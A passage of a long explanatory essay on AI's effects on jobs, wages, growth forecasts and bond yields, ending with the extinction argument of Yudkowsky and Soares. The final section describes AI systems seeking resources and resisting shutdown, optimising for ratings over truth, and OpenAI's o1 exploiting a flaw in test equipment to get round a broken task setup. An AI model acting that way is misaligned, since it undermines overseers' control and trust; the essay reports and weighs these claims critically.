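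Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by allowing statistically for differences between occupations. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths, for ages 22 to 25, in firms they could follow back to 2018:

| Differences allowed for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
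| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss what happened to software firms in 2022. The timing is better evidence that rates explain little, because the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

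The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Young people in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic, but they have lost about 30 since mid-2020. The end of the pandemic boom can account for 13 of the points lost, but not the other 17. However, the decline began before ChatGPT was released, and whatever started it may have continued.

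Researchers disagree about how much of AI's apparent effect on employment is due to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has grown more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, even those that can't easily be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result with payroll data, so the different data sources probably explain the disagreement.

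Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Controlling for it halves the gap, and controlling for all three differences leaves a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates hold at most 35 per cent of the jobs in any one occupation, so comparing exposed with unexposed work largely means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. The gap may exist because students learned less during the pandemic and employers noticed. It may also exist because AI has replaced what graduates learn at university, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. The payroll records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a similar gap appears in occupations that employ few graduates, and worse university teaching can't fully explain the gap there.

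The ADP payroll sample also isn't representative of the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The evidence of a problem for young people is therefore much stronger for professional, information and financial services than for the economy as a whole.

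### Employers that adopted AI and those that did not

If AI caused the decline, employers that use it should have cut back most. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, customer support specialists and software developers, and linked the answers to government records of jobs, hours and earnings. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters. For example, if junior staff fell from 20 to 17 both at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and at those that didn't, adoption would explain none of the fall.

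They found that employment of early-career workers had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Workers who used chatbots had not gained or lost pay or hours compared with those who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

This is strong evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but it is less informative about 2026. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when AI at work mostly meant chatbots. About 40 per cent of workers in the comparison group, whose workplaces did nothing to promote chatbots, had used them anyway. A firm that never buys AI may also stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon, or because a competitor with AI has taken its customers. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss both effects.

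The Danish survey also suggests why time saved hasn't reduced hours. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they put the time into other tasks. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. These new tasks are a small-scale example of Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect.

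*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses American spending records to compare firms, and finds that those most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI. The paper warns that substitution inside some firms doesn't establish a fall in the total demand for labour. In Acemoglu's model, machines are worst for workers when they are barely cheaper than the workers they replace. A machine that saves 97 cents in the dollar leaves firms or their customers with much more to spend on other things, some of which will require human labour.

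In another study of firms' AI spending, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens found that companies adopting more AI tend to hire more people, including beginners. Noah Smith cites this as evidence that AI creates work. But the pattern may equally arise because firms that are already growing buy more software and hire more staff.

### Pay

A fall in demand for workers would normally lower their pay as well as their numbers. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reports that pay has not fallen. Since late 2022, employment in the tenth of American sectors most exposed to AI has dropped by 1 per cent, while average weekly wages there have risen by 8.5 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5 per cent and wages rose by 16.7 per cent. Across 205 occupations, Davis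 found no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth.

Davis thinks AI is replacing beginners while complementing experienced staff. To test this, he calculated each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn new ones. It is under 10 per cent for fast-food cooks and over 100 per cent for lawyers. Among occupations with no premium, wages grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, by about 0.3 percentage points a year for a typical difference in exposure. Among occupations with a very high premium, wages grew slightly faster in the more exposed ones. The effects are small but fit the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge.

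Average pay can also rise because lower-paid workers leave. If a firm employs four juniors at $60,000 and six seniors at $120,000, average pay is $96,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $105,000, although no one's salary has changed. This may explain some of the increase in computer systems design. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided the problem by following people who stayed with the same firm, and found that their basic pay, adjusted for inflation, had grown slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear connection with exposure. But basic pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of what many software engineers earn.

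Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found that real wage growth weakened in highly exposed occupations after 2023, mostly among low earners, and that employment didn't change. They measured exposure by actual use of Claude, whereas Davis used a 2021 index that predates ChatGPT, and the two methods classify different occupations as highly exposed. Because the results depend on how exposure is measured, the safest reading is that AI hasn't yet had a large effect on pay in either direction.

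### Graduates, missing jobs and the whole workforce

The largest recent estimate of lost work is 1.5 million American white-collar jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, take it from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. White-collar employment is about 31.9 million, and would be about 33.4 million if it had followed its 2005–2019 trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. More than half of the 1.5 million are therefore jobs that never existed, and counting them as lost assumes that the earlier trend would have continued through the pandemic. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

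Studies of new graduates seem to contradict each other. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no unusual rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, whether they are compared with recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change this result.

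Both can be right, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop loses a lot of income but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also average over all graduates, including nurses and teachers, whose prospects AI may have barely affected. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work, which slightly supports Lambert and Schindler.

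The clearest null result for the workforce as a whole comes from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), its analysis of 14 October found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that the mix of occupations had shifted with AI's arrival. This is compatible with the Stanford study, because the group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a decline is small. Atkinson, another Dallas Fed economist, calculated early in 2026 that if every job lost among the most exposed young workers had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

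Smith draws a more optimistic conclusion from the national figures. In September 2026 he pointed out that the prime-age employment rate, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, was close to its record high. He added that software developers made up a growing share of all workers, and that there were about as many translators as in 2022, even though AI translates well. He also cited an estimate by *The Economist* that AI had created about a million American jobs, many of them in building and equipping data centres, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers had blamed on it since mid-2023.

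These figures are good evidence against the idea that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but they are less useful on the narrower question. The prime-age rate excludes everyone under 25, and therefore most of the Stanford study's youngest group. Layoff counts omit people whom firms never hired, though *The Economist* thinks the new jobs outnumber those missed hires too. Work on data centres may also end when construction is finished.

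The optimistic and pessimistic figures for software are compatible, because the profession can grow while its main industry shrinks and young developers struggle to find work. The number of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 per cent between October 2022 and July 2025, according to the first version of the Stanford study, which Sivan quotes in a newsletter. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that employment of older developers held steady or grew over the same period. Firms may prefer developers who have seen code go wrong for the work of directing and checking AI that Smith describes. Davis's figure of a 5 per cent fall covers only one industry, computer systems design, and many developers work for banks, retailers and hospitals.

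### Furman's ten people

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks economists underrate what AI can already do. The council had about 35 staff in his time. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. They would attend meetings, brief officials, talk to Congress and test their ideas on other economists, while AI did most of the analysis and drafting.

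He draws partly on his own career. As a junior member of the council's staff under President Clinton, he tracked economic data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches. He thinks AI could do 95 per cent of that work under the direction of senior economists, but could not have replaced him as chair, because a chair spends most of the day with other people. He doesn't think seniority explains the difference. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, a more political White House office, are probably safer than some senior economists at his former council, because they run meetings and build coalitions.

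A computer ranking of tasks would probably score the two offices' economists almost the same, so Furman's comparison is a useful warning about exposure scores. It also fits an argument by Garicano, Li and Wu, reported in Chicago Booth Review, that jobs are hard to automate when their tasks have to be done together. A memo that someone writes alone and emails is easy to separate from other tasks.

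But Furman estimated how many staff a fixed amount of work would require, which is weak evidence of how many economists would have jobs. A council with AI might keep all 35 and answer more questions. Casey Mulligan, a former chief economist of the council, says AI tools he built in two federal offices increased the demand for economists there. Furman also based his estimate on memory and experiment. A system he built produced a 65-page economics paper in about six hours from a short prompt, and he judged the paper not quite good enough for a mid-level journal.

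He worries more about training, because junior staff learn by doing the work AI can now do. He credits his own start to that work and to the mentoring of Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where senior people will come from if the junior posts disappear. Davis has the same worry about office careers in general. A firm that pays to train a beginner may later lose that person to a competitor, so each firm saves money by leaving the training to others. If all of them do so, they will run short of the experienced workers whom AI currently makes more valuable. That shortage would take years to show up in employment data, and it would matter less if AI had acquired the experienced workers' skills by then.

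### AI that does every task

None of these data come from an economy in which AI can do everything, so good figures now are compatible with a collapse later. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise while enough tasks remain for people, then fall quickly. A record employment rate in 2026 fits the rising part of that path as well as it fits Smith's hope that people will always have plenty to do. The decline among young workers is no better a guide to the long-run outcome, since spinning machines put hand spinners out of work without making labour worthless.

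The standard method, which looks for a gap between exposed and unexposed occupations, would also work badly if AI could do every task. Every occupation would then be exposed, and employment could halve in all of them without a gap appearing. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would fail for a similar reason once the firms using AI had driven the others out of business.

An employment gap among experienced workers, such as people in their forties, would be more informative, because it would probably mean that AI was acquiring the tacit knowledge that has protected them. It would also be informative if firms began giving new tasks, such as checking AI's work, to other AI systems from the start, or if pay in an occupation began to fall with the price of compute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main figures every month, which should make such changes visible sooner.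 They say in their summary of the August update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they don't know whether the trends will speed up, level off or reverse.

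## What economists, AI researchers and bond markets expect

Researchers have also asked people to forecast what AI will do over the next twenty-five years, because four years of employment data can't show this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" who had been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours.

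Few experts were willing to spend that long on it. The researchers contacted 4,866 and recruited 121, only two of them from their list of well-known economists. To correct for this, they gave more weight to economists whose experience and location were under-represented. The weighting changes some headline results. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 is 55 per cent with the weights and 58 per cent without them.

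### Three speeds of progress

The survey described three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It can do about half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and a robot can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that can fix the plumbing in any home.

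An ability counts only if AI can match a person on price and reliability, whether or not firms have adopted it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 and the rapid one 14. The AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16 per cent, almost the same as the economists. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI systems now often complete programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, so in programming, at least, AI has more or less reached the slow scenario four years early.

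The table gives the median forecasts for 2050:

| | Latest figure in the survey | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
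| Median household income, in 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Even if AI progresses rapidly, economists expect slower growth than the roughly 4 per cent that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. They expect labour force participation to fall to a level last seen before most women had paid jobs. By comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the missing workers to AI and the rest mainly to ageing. Economists expect unemployment of only 6 per cent in the rapid scenario. This is compatible with the fall in participation because people who give up looking for work leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed.

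The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the same survey, gives the ranges that economists thought 80 per cent likely to contain the truth. For 2050, assuming rapid progress in AI, the range is 1 to 7 per cent for growth and 45.5 to 61 per cent for participation. If participation fell to 45.5 per cent, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

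None of this resembles the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Economists expect the typical household's income to be about $7,000 a year higher with rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast. But the rapid scenario stops short of AGI, because people still set the overall direction and AI surpasses them at most but not all tasks. The survey didn't cover what would happen as the last human tasks ran out, which is when wages collapse in the model.

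### What the experts disagree about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and largely agree about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling the economists' forecasts and splitting the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, into four parts. For GDP growth in 2030, the parts are:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
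|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given speed of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given speed | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the speed | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the speed | 0.3% |

Economists disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. The contrast is sharper for participation in 2050, where disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 40 per cent of the variance and disagreement about the speed of its arrival for 0.2 per cent. In both cases the largest part of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* expects the survey to remain the best set of estimates for some time. It quotes a summary that attributes about 5 per cent of the variance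 to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but nearly all of that 5 per cent is individual forecasters' uncertainty.

The method can produce a different result. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, two forecasters expect growth of 6 or 8 per cent with rapid progress and 2 or 2.4 per cent without it, so differences between the scenarios produce 89 per cent of the variance. Real economists expected much smaller differences between scenarios. Their median forecasts for growth in 2030 were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, while each economist was uncertain by several percentage points within a single scenario.

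A separate panel in February 2026 supports the same conclusion. Compared with the main survey, its median economist gave the rapid scenario a higher probability (20 per cent rather than 10 per cent) but forecast slightly lower growth for 2030 if it happened.

However, the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One economist may have pictured AI that barely qualifies while another pictured superintelligence, and the calculation would count the difference between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because the written explanations suggest that people understood the scenarios in similar ways. The finding also applies only to the people they surveyed, so it is weak evidence about the dispute between those economists and the forecasters who expect AI to go far beyond the rapid scenario within a year or two.

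### Catastrophe in the survey

The survey allowed for catastrophe but couldn't measure small probabilities of it. The instructions told respondents to enter growth of −100 per cent if, for example, human economic activity ceased. But respondents gave only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their distribution. An economist who thought extinction 9 per cent likely could answer honestly without revealing that belief, because even their 10th percentile would describe a world in which people survived.

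The headline ranges also use the median economist's percentiles, so they would have stayed much the same even if a third of economists had put the chance of extinction at 15 per cent and entered −100 for their 10th percentile. The researchers asked people to recheck any median growth forecast below −2 or above 30 per cent in case it was a typing error, but did not require anyone to change it.

Some economists did consider catastrophe. One wrote that humanity might lose control of AI or of global stability, and that the result could destroy most of civilisation, "thus reducing GDP growth to 0". But losing most of civilisation would shrink the economy enormously, not just stop its growth. The forecast of 3.5 per cent growth is therefore almost no guide to how likely these economists think extinction is.

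### Why a faster part doesn't speed up the whole

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may also have stayed too close to the graph of past growth shown beside each survey question.

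The theoretical case for modest growth rests on bottleneck tasks, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the computer as its main example. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. It can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports his historical evidence that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electrification, antibiotics and the internet didn't raise that rate, though they may have been needed to maintain it.

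How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become free and unlimited, and the amount of all other work stays the same, output is multiplied by

*(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))*

as long as σ is below 1. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all mental work, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 per cent. The formula gives this result when σ is 0.2. When σ is 0.5, the same change doubles GDP.

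Both results also leave the former office workers idle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a related formula for AI research, in which people move to the tasks that machines can't do. The exponent is then −1/(1−σ), which makes a large difference:

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.2, nobody moves | σ = 0.2, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
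|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 18 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 316 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The columns in which everyone changes jobs are upper limits for a whole economy, because they assume that an accountant can become an equally good nurse or electrician and that nursing and wiring need only labour. Still, the 19 per cent figure depends on a low σ and on nobody changing jobs, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts either assumption.

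In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti build the argument into a full model of growth. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so firms gain over time by giving machines more tasks. If American firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the private sector would have missed out on 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

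Automation also helps people find new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth in the model speeds up for at least 50 years. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060, when machines take over the last human task.

These dates are tentative. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, which they call a "heroic measurement". About three weeks before the current version, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quoted the paper as finding output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks bottlenecks explain most of the disagreement between economists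 and AI optimists. On the optimists' side, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, on the grounds that machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones assumes.

Jones also points out that bottlenecks can speed up the dangers of AI while delaying its benefits. AI has to improve nearly every step of production to raise output a lot, but disrupting one step can stop everything. A system that is superhuman only at programming might add little to GDP, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, so slow growth is not evidence of safety.

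### The case for explosive growth

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI automates both production and research. In some of these models, growth keeps accelerating. If AI can do the work, owners can double the workforce along with the machines, which roughly doubles output if land and energy don't run short. Some of the new AI workers can do research, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. If the extra research makes the whole economy 10 per cent more productive, output rises to 2.2 times its original level, so owners can afford the next doubling sooner.

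Suppose each doubling of incomes takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes ten, then five, and so on, and the total never exceeds 40 years however many doublings there are. This is how incomes can become infinite by a particular date in Jones and Tonetti's model. A real economy would run out of energy or materials first, but its growth could become extremely fast before then.

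Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked whether AI could make economic growth about ten times faster, or roughly 30 per cent a year. They considered objections including regulation, physical bottlenecks and misaligned AI, and found most unlikely to be decisive. They put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 per cent if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. No group in Karger and colleagues' survey had a median growth forecast near 30 per cent, though some individual experts forecast more than 10 per cent.

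Jones and the supporters of explosive growth agree that it requires machines to take over nearly all tasks. They disagree about how soon that could happen and how much the last few tasks would matter. The 150 years of steady growth give Jones some support, but people did a large share of the work and nearly all the thinking throughout, so the record can't show what would happen if they did neither. Even very capable AI might leave some bottlenecks in place. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that growth will depend on the cost of having people verify what machines produce, which doesn't fall just because the machines get cheaper.

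The feedback may start within AI research, which doesn't require physical work such as harvesting crops or building houses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that for this research to keep accelerating, AI must keep taking over tasks that only human researchers can do. Otherwise, those tasks will come to limit the pace. AI must also keep needing less computing power to run, so that a laboratory can use more automated researchers on the same computers.

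The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, believes this acceleration has begun. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a great deal. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The economists in the survey gave a 14 per cent chance to a weaker achievement by the end of 2030. Academic AI researchers have also tended to expect later dates. In a survey of 2,778 of them by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, the median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047.

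The AI Futures Project bases its new dates mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory. That is more direct evidence than a comparison with electricity, but it comes from a single company and doesn't show whether the speed-up will last once only the hardest human tasks remain. The forecast also covers what AI will be able to do rather than GDP. Superhuman researchers could exist for some years before anyone had built enough power stations and robots for the economy to grow at 10 per cent.

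### Interest rates as a test

Surveys cost people nothing if they are wrong, whereas investors lose money. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023) therefore looked at bond markets in *AGI and the EMH*, whose title refers to the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. (Halperin is also one of the authors of the Karger survey.) They start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

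*r = ρ + h + θg*

Here *ρ* is impatience, the extra that people want for waiting a year even if nothing else changes. *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *θ* is how fast an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra pound half as much.

The equation describes the return a saver needs for giving up £100 today. With impatience of 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, she wants about £103 next year, including £1 for waiting and £2 because she will be richer by then and need the money less. The real interest rate is therefore 3 per cent. If she expects her income to grow by 10 per cent, she has little reason to save, and the rate has to be 11 per cent. If growth stays at 2 per cent but she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that everyone will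 die, she wants compensation for that too, and the rate is 5 per cent.

The prospect of either great wealth or extinction should therefore raise interest rates, because either makes saving less attractive. Rates were low at the end of 2022, when inflation-protected American government bonds with 30 years to run yielded about 1.6 per cent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in their essay, published around then, that investors didn't expect either kind of transformative AI within those 30 years. In 2025 the same yield was mostly around 2.5 per cent. The rise fits their argument, but the Federal Reserve had raised its own rates and the government was borrowing heavily, so AI may not have contributed. With *ρ* and *θ* at 1, a yield of 2.5 per cent leaves only 1.5 points for growth and extinction risk together, which is less than ordinary growth has been.

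*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for a more direct connection by examining American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields should have risen if each release made investors expect a transformed economy or a catastrophe sooner. Instead, they typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the terms of the equation, investors came to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely. But there were few major releases in those two years, and other news also moves bonds over several weeks. An impressive new model can also fall short of what investors had expected.

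### How much a low yield rules out

A low yield is good evidence that investors don't regard transformative AI as the likeliest outcome. It is much weaker evidence that they give it no chance. Suppose that growth may stay at 2 per cent for ten years and then jump to 10 per cent for the following twenty, or that humanity may die out at some point within the 30 years. With *ρ* and *θ* still at 1, the equation implies these yields on a 30-year bond:

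| Probability of the event | Yield if the event is explosive growth | Yield if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |

A 10 per cent chance of extinction would add less than half a percentage point to the yield, and ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can hide a change of that size. Possible riches also have a small effect, because a bond is worth most to people in the futures where they stay relatively poor, so those futures count for more in its price. Bond yields are therefore compatible with the economists' 14 per cent chance of rapid progress. They are much harder to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's dates, if superhuman AI would quickly bring either explosive growth or extinction. Investors who saw a 50 per cent chance of one or the other within two years would want a yield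 about two percentage points higher.

Investors could also be wrong. Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if it happens, and profits only if other investors become frightened first. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that such a person could borrow cheaply and spend the money now, or bet on rates rising before AGI arrives. But a bet against 30-year bonds can lose money for years before it pays, and few fund managers could keep their clients that long. Pension funds and foreign central banks also buy these bonds for reasons unrelated to growth.

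The equation also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. A worker who expects to lose wages to AI should save more. If she expects her consumption to shrink by 2 per cent a year, *g* is −2 and she would accept a real rate of −1 per cent. Owners of AI companies who expect to become rich would want to save less, which pushes rates up. If AI makes some people much richer and many others poorer, the two effects may partly cancel out, and yields could stay low even during the upheaval that pessimists about jobs fear.

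Even a clear rise in yields wouldn't show whether investors expected extinction or fast growth. A real rate of 5 per cent could mean a 2 per cent yearly chance of extinction with ordinary growth, or no such risk and growth of 4 per cent. Share prices might help to distinguish the two, since fast growth would raise companies' future profits and extinction would end them. But higher interest rates also make future profits worth less today, so shares could fall even if investors expected AI to make everyone rich.

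## The extinction argument and economists' answers to it

The best-known argument that AI will kill everyone comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky has been making it since the 2000s, and by 2022 he had nearly given up hope. On 1 April that year, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), he announced in what was ostensibly a joke that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In September 2025 he and Soares published the argument as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four main steps:

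1. People can build AI that is far more capable than any human.
2. Training doesn't reliably give such a system the aims its makers intended.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and impossible to achieve after a shutdown, so the system will take resources and resist attempts to switch it off.
4. Humans would lose the resulting conflict.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Even if it didn't hate people, it would use the land, energy and materials they need to live, much as a builder destroys an anthill that happens to be on the site.

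### From capability to extinction

In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. The example comes from *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with four others as a shorter statement of the argument. Human ability wasn't a natural stopping point in Go, and it is hard to see why it would be one in science or engineering. Noah Smith accepts this part of the argument but rejects much of the rest.

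Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its aims by hand. Many different aims could produce the same good answers during training. A system that aimed to help users and one that aimed to get high ratings from them would behave alike until a false answer earned a higher rating than a true one. Similarly, natural selection favoured traits that led humans to have more descendants, but humans invented contraception.

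An aim in this sense is the outcome a system's behaviour steers towards, and a system can have one without having feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, defends its pawns because they help it win. Yudkowsky sees the same persistence in a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. o1 searched the network, found a flaw in the test equipment and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. Yudkowsky thinks this persistence comes from the same training that makes a model good at hard questions, so companies can't easily remove it without making the model less useful. But o1 was pursuing the task OpenAI had given it and didn't resist a shutdown, so the episode supports only part of the argument.

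The argument is weakest where it moves from unreliable training to certain disaster. It is hard to dispute that training sometimes produces aims nobody intended. But extinction follows only if those aims are also incompatible with human survival and developers fail to notice in time. Bensinger and colleagues call wrong goals "very likely", but that is a judgement about a kind of system nobody has yet built.

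### Why trade might not protect people

An economist's natural reply is that even a vastly superior AI would gain by trading with humans. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answered both this reply and the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap for Earth would lose that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it, or pay $77 for a biscuit he can buy for less elsewhere.

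Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theory and gives his own example of it. Two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To end up with 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

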